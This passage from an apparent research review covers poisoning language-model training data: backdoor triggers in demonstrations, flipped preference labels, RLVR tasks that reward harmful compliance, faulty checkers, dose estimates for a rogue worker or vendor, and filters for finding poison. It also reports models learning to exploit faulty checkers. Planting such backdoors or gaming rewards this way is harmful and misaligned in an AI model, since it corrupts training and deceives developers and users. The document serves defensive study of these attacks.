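Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned models through the full training that a developer would use before release. In smaller tests, further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The success rate of Llama's backdoor fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the German backdoor's success rate below 30%. However, those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not include anything similar.

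Boisvert and colleagues found their agent backdoors much harder to remove. The attack's success rate on the customer service tasks stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. They had planted that backdoor with a 50% poisoning rate, so it was probably much stronger than one from a single contractor. A more realistic test began with 200 poisoned recordings and continued with reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The agent's task completion rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, and the reward depended only on finishing them, so the training did not discourage the theft.

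Anthropic, summarising its work with Souly, says it is unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or for complex behaviours such as inserting flaws into code. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more complex behaviour and a fuller training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three Qwen3 models, then trained each model to act as an agent using clean demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program when triggered by a file path containing the word "anthropic".

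The backdoor survived and was strongest in the largest model. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the agent ran the attacker's command at least once on 93% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 13% at 0.6 billion. These figures make the attack look more reliable than it is, because a success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 93% result. But an agent that many people use every day would give an attacker far more than 32 chances.

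The amount of poisoned text was also much larger than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens. One-thousandth of the 100 billion training tokens is 100 million. But Hu and colleagues still saw some successful attacks on the largest model at a rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. Its poison made models favour one named person or thing over another, without a secret trigger. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Clean training may correct a general preference more easily than a triggered behaviour, because ordinary examples can touch on the same subjects but almost never contain an attacker's trigger.

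## Poisoned tasks for reinforcement learning with automatic checking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no preference labels for a hostile annotator to flip, but people still write the tasks. Guo, Shi and colleagues showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) that 200 poisoned tasks can plant a backdoor even if every reference answer is correct and the checker works as intended.

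### Who sells tasks and simulated workplaces

A task consists of a prompt and a checker, also called a grader or verifier. For a maths problem, the checker may compare the model's answer with a reference answer. An agent also needs an environment, meaning the software it works in, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program.

Developers buy tasks and environments because models improve by practising on work that a program can score, and good tasks are scarce. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI, found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. They also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

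Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing all sell environments as well as labels. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects include environments. Halluminate, which simulates financial work, has only nine staff, but its chief executive says four of the top five American labs with closed models are paying customers. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, another startup, pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

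Deeptune, which Mercor agreed to buy in July 2026, also sells reinforcement learning environments. *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* (Foody, 2026) says that frontier labs, which it doesn't name, use these environments and that Mercor was already a customer. Deeptune builds the software and Mercor's experts write the tasks and checkers, a division of labour also described in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). With all of this work in one company, an intruder like the one who breached Mercor in March might be able to alter a task and its checker together.

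A poisoned environment could reach several developers and stay in use for a long time. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so developers have a good reason to share environments. SemiAnalysis reports that developers reuse website copies for future models and feed records of earlier attempts back into training. If a poisoned task rewarded a harmful answer, that answer could later become a training example.

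### Why wrong reference answers do little damage

A task's author writes the prompt, the reference answer and sometimes the checker. The developer generates the model's attempts and decides how to train on them.

The crudest sabotage would be to supply wrong reference answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain why random errors usually do limited harm. If the errors don't depend on what the model writes, the average reward for an answer is:

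average reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *c*

Here *a* is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, *b* is the share of right answers that it rejects, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the same direction.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without the errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Even so, a poisoner with a small share of the tasks would need something more systematic than wrong answers.

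### How a maths problem can reward compliance

Guo and colleagues put the poison in the prompt. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary task, such as a maths problem, with a harmful request and a long set of instructions that serves as the trigger. Under these instructions, a model that refuses the harmful request must stop without solving the maths problem. The checker scores only the maths answer, so a model that refuses gets no reward, while a model that complies and solves the problem gets the full reward.

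The researchers trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm gives attempt *i* the following advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, and mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

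Guo and colleagues used eight attempts per task. Suppose the model refuses six times, and twice complies and solves the problem. The rewards are six zeros and two ones, which average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.43. Each compliant attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each refusal has an advantage of −0.58, so training favours compliance. Once the model complies seven times out of eight, the one remaining refusal has an advantage of −2.65, and training discourages it even more strongly.

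If the model refuses all eight times, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. As with PPO in the SUDO experiment, the attack therefore needs a model that occasionally complies. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do comply occasionally, given enough tries.

The honest tasks never reward a refusal, so they don't counteract the poison. But the attack has a weak point, because a model that declined the harmful request and still solved the maths problem would earn the full reward, so it would have no incentive to comply.

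### Results on five models

The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to each of three training sets, which contained about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming exercises. The poisoned share averaged about 2%, but was closer to 2.5% for maths. The table gives the attack success rate before and after training on each poisoned set.

| Model | Before | Maths | Science | Code |
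|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

A developer watching the usual measures would have seen a normal training run. Qwen2.5-7B's maths accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, about as much as with clean data. Its safety score without the trigger fell from 35.0% to 33.2%, but training on clean data also lowered it, to 33.5%. A starting score of 35% is surprisingly low for a model with safety training, so this test may not be a good measure of safety.

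Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, but their table doesn't support this. The average attack success rate rises from 13.9% before training to 69.0% across the 15 poisoned runs, an increase of 55 percentage points. The share of requests without a harmful answer falls from 86% to 31%, a relative drop of 64%.

Even 55 points probably overstates the poison's effect, because the trigger's instructions also make an unpoisoned model more compliant. In a separate test on three benchmarks, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to an average of 14% of plain requests and 23% of requests with the trigger. After poisoned training, it gave harmful answers to 65% of requests with the trigger. For this model, training therefore seems to have added about 42 points. The main table implies 53, but its baseline of 13.9% matches the result for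 plain requests.

The attack success rate also counts a request as a success if any of eight tries produces a harmful answer. If every request were equally likely to succeed, a 13% chance per try would be enough to give Qwen2.5-7B's 67.1% success rate. Counting eight tries matters less here than it would for a backdoor that has to work the first time, because an attacker who knows the trigger can try again.

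As in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the attack worked about equally well in larger and smaller training sets as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

Demonstrations still planted a backdoor more efficiently, since about 50 had a similar effect to 200 poisoned tasks. But the backdoor from RLVR generalized better. On harmful agent tasks and requests for malicious code, which the training data didn't cover, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for a backdoor from 200 demonstrations. The comparison is uneven, because the demonstrations' trigger was a single made-up word, whereas the RLVR trigger was a long set of instructions that encouraged the model to answer.

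### Whether a reviewer would notice

Anyone who read one of these prompts would probably reject it, because there is no reason for a maths problem to include a request for a phishing email. The long instructions would look even stranger if they appeared in 200 tasks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger's length makes it easier to detect. A filter that searched an order of maths tasks for harmful requests would probably find the poisoned ones too. In the SUDO experiment, by contrast, harmful prompts were a normal part of the project.

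Automatic quality checks would be less likely to catch a poisoned task. Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that a model solves sometimes but not always, with a minimum success rate of about 2% to 3%. Poisoned tasks can meet that standard, because the model has to succeed sometimes for the attack to work. Their reference answers would also pass a check. One founder mentioned having a second annotator solve a task without seeing the answer. This would expose the poison, because the annotator has to read the prompt.

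Developers can afford to have somebody read the tasks they buy, because they already spend around $2,400 per task on computing during training, on top of the purchase price. Barber and Denain cite this estimate from the startup Mechanize. Large sets of cheap maths problems are more likely to go unread, particularly if a developer downloads them for free.

The attack also takes preparation. Guo and colleagues used other models to choose which tasks to poison. Without one step of this selection, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. A worker who just attached harmful requests to random maths problems would probably achieve much less.

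### Faults planted in the checker

An attacker who also writes the checker doesn't need a harmful request in the prompt. Suppose a programming task asks for a login system for the Larkspur project, and one of its tests passes only if the database contains the user's exact password. The model would fail the test if it stored a salted hash instead of plain text. A reviewer would have to read the test carefully to see the problem, and might take it for an honest mistake.

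Models can learn to exploit this kind of consistent fault thoroughly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which researchers planted a fault that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A developer would quickly notice such a collapse, but a fault that affected only Larkspur tasks would barely change the overall score.

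Checkers that nobody has tampered with also contain many faults, which would help a planted fault pass as an ordinary bug. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, that got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures where a test suite accepts wrong answers, task by task, before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such faults by giving checkers many unusual answers. Both methods could find general faults, but they could easily miss one that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase.

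In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) tested a hostile checker on Tinker, a commercial service that trains models on tasks and rewards supplied by its customers. Their checker gave harmful answers higher scores. After training, the harmfulness score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from below 6 to between 53 and 79 on three benchmarks. They say such an attack can cost as little as $20. But they controlled all the training tasks and did not try to hide the result behind a trigger, so the attack would be harder for a vendor that supplies a small part of a developer's data.

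The proposed defence is to mix answers known to be harmful with the model's own and compare the checker's scores. If the harmful answers score higher, the service reverses the reward. A developer could test purchased checkers this way, although the test would expose a backdoor only if it included the right trigger.

### The belief that checkable rewards are safe

Guo and colleagues' attack enters through the prompts, which contradicts Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that, because GRPO uses no preference labels, it leaves "no injection surface" for an attacker trying to corrupt alignment training. Exact matching of answers wouldn't stop the attack either, because the rewarded maths answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi document a related belief that checkable rewards are hard to game, and note that one research team called exact matching "unhackable".

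Errors are easier to prove in checkable tasks than in preference labels. A developer can solve a maths problem again and prove that the reference answer is wrong, whereas two honest people may disagree about which of two answers is better. But solving the problem again verifies only the part of the response that the checker examines.

A checker that also examined the rest of the response could penalise the model for complying with a harmful request. Plato says that, to stop agents from gaming the test, it checks how they reached their results, including whether they followed the rules. Such checks would make Guo and colleagues' attack harder if the rules covered harmful requests and the attacker couldn't change the rules.

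## How much data one worker or one vendor could corrupt

These experiments used anywhere from about 30 poisoned demonstrations to more than 2,000 poisoned preference pairs. Whether an attacker could supply that many depends partly on how much of a dataset one person produces. Developers rarely publish this, but Anthropic did for the data that Rando and Tramèr later poisoned in the SUDO experiment.

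### How few people produced Anthropic's data

Anthropic collected the data mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of it, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The harmlessness data came from red teaming, in which workers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. More people shared that work, but about 50 of some 300 workers still made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022).

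The SUDO experiment used about 42,500 preference pairs from this project. If 20 people produced 80% of them, each contributed an average of 1,700 pairs, or 4% of the total. If 50 people did, the average was 680 pairs, or 1.6%. Both averages are well above the 212 pairs that corrupted the reward model, but below the roughly 2,130 that planted the backdoor in the chat model. The estimate of 680 is probably the better guide because it comes from red teaming. By that estimate, a worker would have had to produce about three times the average for those 50 people to supply 2,130 pairs.

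The attacker would have needed about a day to produce the 212 pairs and about two weeks to produce the 2,130 pairs. Ganguli and colleagues report that workers could finish at least two tasks an hour, each made up of five conversations. A conversation can yield several preference pairs because the worker chooses between two answers at every turn. At a cautious estimate of 2.5 pairs per conversation, a worker produces 25 pairs an hour, or 1,000 in a 40-hour week. Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 per task on Mechanical Turk, so it would have paid the attacker roughly $1,300 to $1,600 for the 2,130 pairs.

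These figures assume the attacker poisons every pair. An attacker who poisoned only one in ten, to look like an honest worker, would have to handle 2,120 pairs, more than the average for the busiest 20, to deliver 212 poisoned ones. Delivering 2,130 would mean handling half the dataset.

An attacker would not have needed to be very careful about the labels to pass Anthropic's checks. Bai and colleagues spot-checked how sophisticated and varied workers' writing was, but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. They found gold questions hard to adapt to open-ended conversations. Their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The attacker would have been more likely to be caught by repeating the trigger, because a spot-check could reveal it. An attacker who wrote well might have joined the group of about 30 "select" workers to whom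 Anthropic regularly sent high-priority tasks.

Late in the project, some of Anthropic's workers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, could also edit a model's answer, and Anthropic stored the edited version as the better one. Content injection requires this kind of access. Fu and colleagues carried out that attack by rewriting 4,824 preferred answers to mention a name such as Tesla. Bai and colleagues say that edits affected less than 10% of the roughly 22,000 pairs from that phase, so all the Upwork editors together made fewer than about 2,200 edits, less than half the number used in the attack.

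### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

How these doses scale to a larger dataset depends on whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed poisoning rate. For demonstrations, the evidence favours a fixed number. When Souly and colleagues made the training set 100 times larger, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose only from about 30 to 34.

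They found the same in a pretraining test. They took three saved versions of one model, the last of which had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, and trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had learned the backdoor after four batches.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, using a backdoor that makes an agent place a hidden tool call. It trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as planted if it worked at least 90% of the time. The backdoor never met that threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, or when 750 made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and even the largest dataset was tiny compared with a million examples.

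The evidence that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples comes mostly from preference data, and it is weaker. Rando and Tramèr favoured the rate, but their test made two passes over the same prompts instead of adding new ones. Fu and colleagues report their results by rate, but they kept the dataset the same size, so the number rose with the rate. Going from 1% to 3% of 160,800 pairs also raised the number of poisoned pairs from 1,608 to 4,824, so their results fit either explanation. Their fitted equations are also unreliable in places. At a 3% rate, the equation for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla, but their main test found 65%.

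The two explanations give very different doses for a dataset of one million examples.

| Attack | Dose in the experiment | Dose if the number matters | Dose if the rate matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, from demonstrations | 30 of 1,000 | 35 | 30,000 |
| SUDO in the reward model | 212 of 42,500 | 212 | 5,000 |
| SUDO in the chat model | 2,130 of 42,500 | 2,130 | 50,000 |
| Mentions of Tesla | 4,824 of 160,800 | 4,824 | 30,000 |

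The figure of 35 comes from applying Souly and colleagues' equation to a dataset ten times the size of the largest they tested. The 30,000 beside it is hard to believe, because by the same reasoning a set of 100,000 would need 3,000 poisoned demonstrations, but about 34 were enough. Nobody has ruled out the figures in either column for the three preference attacks.

The poisoning rate could matter for preference data even if it doesn't for demonstrations, because a developer with a million pairs may not use every prompt for PPO. If 2,130 of the million prompts contained SUDO and the developer picked 50,000 at random, PPO would include only about 107 of the prompts with SUDO. The original experiment used all 2,130.

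The trigger could also matter if, unlike SUDO, it is a word that honest workers write. Suppose the trigger is "please" and one honest prompt in 1,000 ends with it. A set of 42,500 pairs would then contain about 43 honest examples that contradict the poison, and a set of a million would contain 1,000. An attacker using a common trigger would probably need more poisoned pairs as the dataset grew.

Researchers could settle whether the number or the rate of poisoned preference pairs matters by varying the two separately. The public safety dataset that Wang, Wu and colleagues used for *RLHFPoison* is large enough for this, with about 330,000 pairs. In separate tests, researchers could plant 1,650 poisoned pairs in a random tenth of the dataset (a rate of 5%), the same 1,650 in the whole dataset (0.5%), and 16,500 in the whole dataset (5%). If the number matters, the 1,650 pairs should work about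 equally well in the tenth and in the whole dataset. If the rate matters, they should fail in the whole dataset, while the 16,500 should succeed.

The researchers would have to keep the learning rate the same throughout, since it also affects the required dose. They should also try both PPO and DPO, with a rare trigger and a common one. With PPO, they should compare runs that use every prompt with runs that use a fixed number of them.

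### One worker, ten workers and a vendor

Suppose a developer orders a million preference pairs and a million demonstrations as separate ten-week projects. A full-time worker ranks 1,000 pairs a week, as estimated above. Demonstrations take longer to write, so assume 100 a week, or 24 minutes each. The table shows what three attackers could supply if they poisoned one example in ten. The third is an intruder who can change everything at a vendor that supplies a fifth of the order.

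| Attacker | Pairs handled | Pairs poisoned | Demonstrations handled | Demonstrations poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ten workers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Vendor intruder | 200,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

A lone worker who writes demonstrations is the most worrying case, because 100 poisoned demonstrations is almost three times the 35 that Souly and colleagues' equation gives. The worker could reach 35 by poisoning fewer than one demonstration in 25. That share depends heavily on the type of work. A specialist who needs four hours for each demonstration would write only 100 in ten weeks, and would have to poison about a third of them. The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples, which is more than one cautious worker could supply.

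If the effect depends on the number of poisoned preference pairs, a lone worker's 1,000 pairs could corrupt the reward model but would be only about half the number needed for the chat model. If it depends on their share of the data, those pairs make up 0.1% of the order, far below even the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model.

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, ten coordinated workers could supply every amount of poisoned data tested in the experiments. If it depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, their 10,000 poisoned pairs are 1% of the order, which is enough to corrupt the reward model. The chat model would need 5%, so the workers would have to poison half of the pairs they ranked, and even a careless vendor would have a good chance of noticing that.

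The intruder at the vendor could poison enough data whether the attack depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their absolute number. If the share matters, planting SUDO in the chat model at a 5% rate would mean altering 50,000 pairs, or a quarter of the vendor's delivery. This is a large change, but an intruder who makes it after review has less reason to keep the poison rare. If the absolute number matters, changing about 1% of the delivery would be enough.

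A lone attacker who rents ten accounts still has only one person's working hours, so using them all fully would require paying taskers or having a chatbot do the work. A chatbot could write demonstrations much faster than 100 a week, so the figures for workers are not upper limits on how much data one person could corrupt.

### What the estimates leave out

Workers cannot choose their tasks, and much of an attacker's work may never reach the dataset they want to poison. Ganguli and colleagues assigned red-teamers at random to different models and trained the harmlessness reward model on comparisons from only one of them. That model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attempts, or about 46%, so on average more than half of an attacker's attempts would not have entered the reward model's training data. Workers outside the select group also received red-teaming tasks less regularly, so an attacker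 ready to work full-time might have had no red-teaming to do.

Anthropic also discarded pairs for which the worker gave the weakest possible preference. This would have removed any wrong label that a poisoner tried to pass off as a close call by choosing that setting.

The estimates for preference pairs assume that one person decides each label. In the ten-week project, labeling a million pairs would take 100 full-time workers. If the platform instead gave every pair to three of those 100 people and kept the majority label, ten coordinated attackers would control about 2.6% of the labels instead of 10%, and a lone attacker would control none.

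Mixing data from several vendors limits the poisoning rate but not the number of poisoned examples. An intruder at a vendor that supplies 4% of the data could not poison 5% of it, even by poisoning the entire delivery. In an order of a million examples, that vendor would still supply 40,000, more than enough to hide 35 poisoned demonstrations or 2,130 poisoned pairs.

If a developer discards a random half of the data it bought, the number of poisoned examples halves but their rate stays the same. An attacker who needs a fixed number can compensate by supplying twice as many. Filtering gives the developer a lasting advantage only if it removes poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones.

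Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor in both language models and an image classifier. They conclude that checking examples one at a time can underestimate what the whole dataset will teach a model.

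## Searching delivered data for poison

When a dataset arrives, the developer can read every example in it but doesn't know whether any are poisoned, what the trigger might be, or what it would make a model do. The vendor checks mainly for careless work, which a competent poisoner avoids. The developer has time to search, because poison can't affect a model until training begins.

### Why a good filter can still fail

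Suppose a developer buys 100,000 demonstrations, of which 250 are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 225 of the poisoned examples, misses the other 25, and also flags about 1,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in five of the flagged examples are poisoned, so a reviewer who checks only a few of them might see nothing wrong.

The false alarms do little harm if the developer deletes everything the filter flags, since that removes only 1.2% of the data. They matter more if the developer wants to know whether anyone poisoned the data, because a completely clean dataset would also produce about 1,000 flags. If the filter's real false-alarm rate on this kind of data were 1.2% instead of 1%, clean examples alone would produce nearly as many flags as the poisoned delivery.

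The 25 missed examples are a more serious problem. Among 100,000 demonstrations, they would still give an attack success rate of about 66%, according to the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results. The filter would have to catch 96% of the poison, leaving ten examples, to lower that rate to 7%.

### Unusual words

The simplest search ranks words by how much more often they occur in the delivery than in a trusted dataset of the same kind. If "Larkspur" occurs 250 times in the delivery and never in the trusted set, it ranks near the top, and the developer reads the examples that contain it.

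Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a filter like this on a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. On a clean dataset of their own, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples, so the 1% in the example above is optimistic.

ONION, an older filter, deletes words that make a sentence harder to predict. It suits triggers like SUDO, which raised the unpredictability of prompts by 59% in tests by Dutta and colleagues. The angry sentences in their GREAT attack raised it by only 2.7%. When they ran ONION on data containing 2,000 different angry sentences, the attack success rate fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. They had poisoned a large share of the data, 10%, but fluent angry sentences, such as a complaint about a referee, also contain few odd words for ONION to delete.

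### A second label for every pair

A developer can also have another annotator or a model relabel the preference pairs without seeing the original labels. Flipped labels should then show up as disagreements.

Honest labellers disagree too often for a second round of labelling to work well alone. Suppose a second labeller checked the SUDO data, which has 212 flipped pairs, and agreed with honest labels 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers. The labeller would disagree with about 15,600 honest labels and 134 flipped ones, so fewer than 1% of the disagreements would be poison.

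Counting the disagreements for each word gives a much clearer result. If SUDO had no connection with the labels, the second labeller would disagree on about 78 of the 212 prompts that contain it, with a standard deviation of 7. Disagreement on 134 would stand out even if the developer tested thousands of words. But a developer who relabelled only a tenth of the data would probably miss it, because there would be about 13 disagreements where about 8 were expected. The test would also fail against GREAT at a 1% dose, because each sentence appears only about four times.

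Using a model as the second labeller makes it affordable to check every example. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes, and remove every example that matched one. This judge caught all the BadMagick examples and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, some of which were harmful even without the trigger. A judge that was told what attack to look for also caught every example in a dataset about Israeli dishes that plants a hidden behaviour. Word counts had caught none of them.

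A developer doesn't normally know what attack to look for. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 three levels of information about their attack, from a general description of backdoors to details of the style of the angry sentences. The model caught more poison and raised fewer false alarms with each increase in information.

Another option is to train two reward models that check each other's data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tests this with 40% label noise, but random errors on that scale are very different from a backdoor. If both reward models learn from the same delivery, both may learn that SUDO reverses the right answer, and they would agree on the poisoned pairs.

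### Outliers inside the model

Some filters look for poison in a model's internal activity instead of the text. The best known, spectral signatures, works in four steps:

1. Train a model on the delivered data.
2. Run each example through it and record the numbers in its last layer as a vector, *x*ᵢ.
3. Find the direction *v* along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((*x*ᵢ − mean(*x*)) · *v*)² and remove those with the highest scores.

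This works on image classifiers because the trigger alone can determine the output, so its signal dominates the last layer and separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models trained with DPO, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned.

They also tried grouping the pairs by their gradients, which describe how each pair would change the model. The poisoned pairs were spread across the groups. The few mostly poisoned groups contained only one to five pairs each, so deleting them would hardly have weakened the attack.

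A third filter removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that poison contradicts the rest of the data and is therefore hard to fit. It missed most of the poison, probably because poisoned pairs stop being hard to fit once the model has learned the trigger. If a reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points higher whenever SUDO is present, a flipped pair has a loss of 0.13, the same as a clean pair whose preferred answer scores 2 points higher.

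The same problem may affect the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which treats wrong labels as rare outliers. The method allows individual labels to be treated as errors during training, but penalises this so that most labels are accepted as correct. A model that learned a rule about SUDO would fit all 212 flipped labels without treating any of them as an error.

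Pathmanathan and colleagues got better results by removing the pairs with the lowest loss. This caught 60% of the poisoned pairs they had selected for their expected influence, but failed on poisoned pairs chosen at random or by their gradients. Even with 60% caught, about 850 poisoned pairs would remain, or 2% of the data, well above the 0.5% that the influence-based attack needed on Llama 2 7B.

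### Tracing a bad answer to its examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if the developer added or removed one training example, without retraining the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to preference pairs. The developer first assembles a small validation set of pairs with trusted labels, and then calculates for each training pair *d*:

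influence(*d*) = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*d*)

Here ∇L is the slope of the validation loss with respect to the model's parameters, ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss on the training pair, and H is the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the validation set.

If a one-parameter model has a validation slope of 0.4 and a curvature of 2, a training pair with a slope of −0.3 has an influence of 0.06. The positive sign means the pair raises validation loss, so it is worth inspecting. A pair with a slope of 0.3 has an influence of −0.06 and lowers the loss.

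A real model has millions or billions of parameters, so the slopes take up a lot of space. Min and colleagues compressed them from 160 megabytes per pair to 256 kilobytes. For a million pairs, that reduces the total from 160 terabytes to 256 gigabytes, which is practical for a large developer.

They tested the method on 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. With a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was concise, influence functions found the flipped labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. They also ran the method on Anthropic's original data, and human annotators judged that 47 of 100 flagged pairs had the wrong label. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with about 37% of the Anthropic workers' choices overall, which makes this second result less impressive.

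In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) flipped 20% of the labels for one class of handwritten digits. Influence functions also found nearly 90% of these wrong labels. A wrongly labelled digit is a plain error, whereas a flipped preference may look like a matter of taste.

This method is limited on the day the data arrives, because the developer has to suspect a behaviour before it can build a validation set to trace it. Min and colleagues knew they were looking for a preference for long answers and built their set accordingly. If a validation set contains no prompts with SUDO, pairs that affect only SUDO prompts will have almost no influence on it.

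Tracing is more useful after someone has seen the backdoor work. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) starts from a prompt that triggers the planted behaviour and looks for the training examples responsible. When 5% of about 5,000 examples were poisoned, its method, which uses the model's internal representations, identified the poison with nearly 100% precision. Methods based only on gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar. This conflicts with *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of toxic training text, which states that influence functions outperform methods based on representations. The best method probably depends on the kind of poison.

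The 5% poisoning rate also makes high precision easier to achieve. A method that wrongly flagged one clean example in 1,000 would make about five mistakes in a set of 5,000 but 100 in a set of 100,000.

### Comparing workers' labels

If the vendor supplies a worker ID with each label, the developer can look for suspicious workers as well as suspicious examples. The basic method takes the majority label on each pair that several workers have judged, then measures how often each worker agrees with the majority. It recomputes the labels with more weight on reliable workers, and repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies a version of this idea, estimating each annotator's reliability and giving more weight in training to labels that annotators agree about.

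A careful poisoner is hard to distinguish from a slightly below-average worker. If honest workers agree with a second label 63% of the time, a poisoner who flips 100 of 1,000 labels would agree 60.4% of the time on average. Four or five of every 100 honest workers would score that low by chance. Checking 10,000 labels per worker would reduce the variation due to chance, but not the variation due to honest differences in taste.

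COBRA, a method by Haider and colleagues, compares groups instead of individuals. It divides feedback into trusted and suspicious groups, scores each for consistency, and gives the trusted group more influence when its members agree. When the feedback becomes unstable, it relies on the group whose scores vary least. The promotional page for *COBRA* reports 73% accuracy with corrupted feedback, compared with 48% without protection. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

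These results are encouraging for feedback that does obvious damage, as it must have done to lower accuracy to 48%. But a backdoor can leave a reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts intact, as it did in the SUDO experiment. Following the most consistent group could even help an attacker, because ten people who all apply the same secret rule may be more consistent than ten honest people with different tastes. The method therefore depends heavily on choosing the trusted group well.

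### Reading a reward model's features

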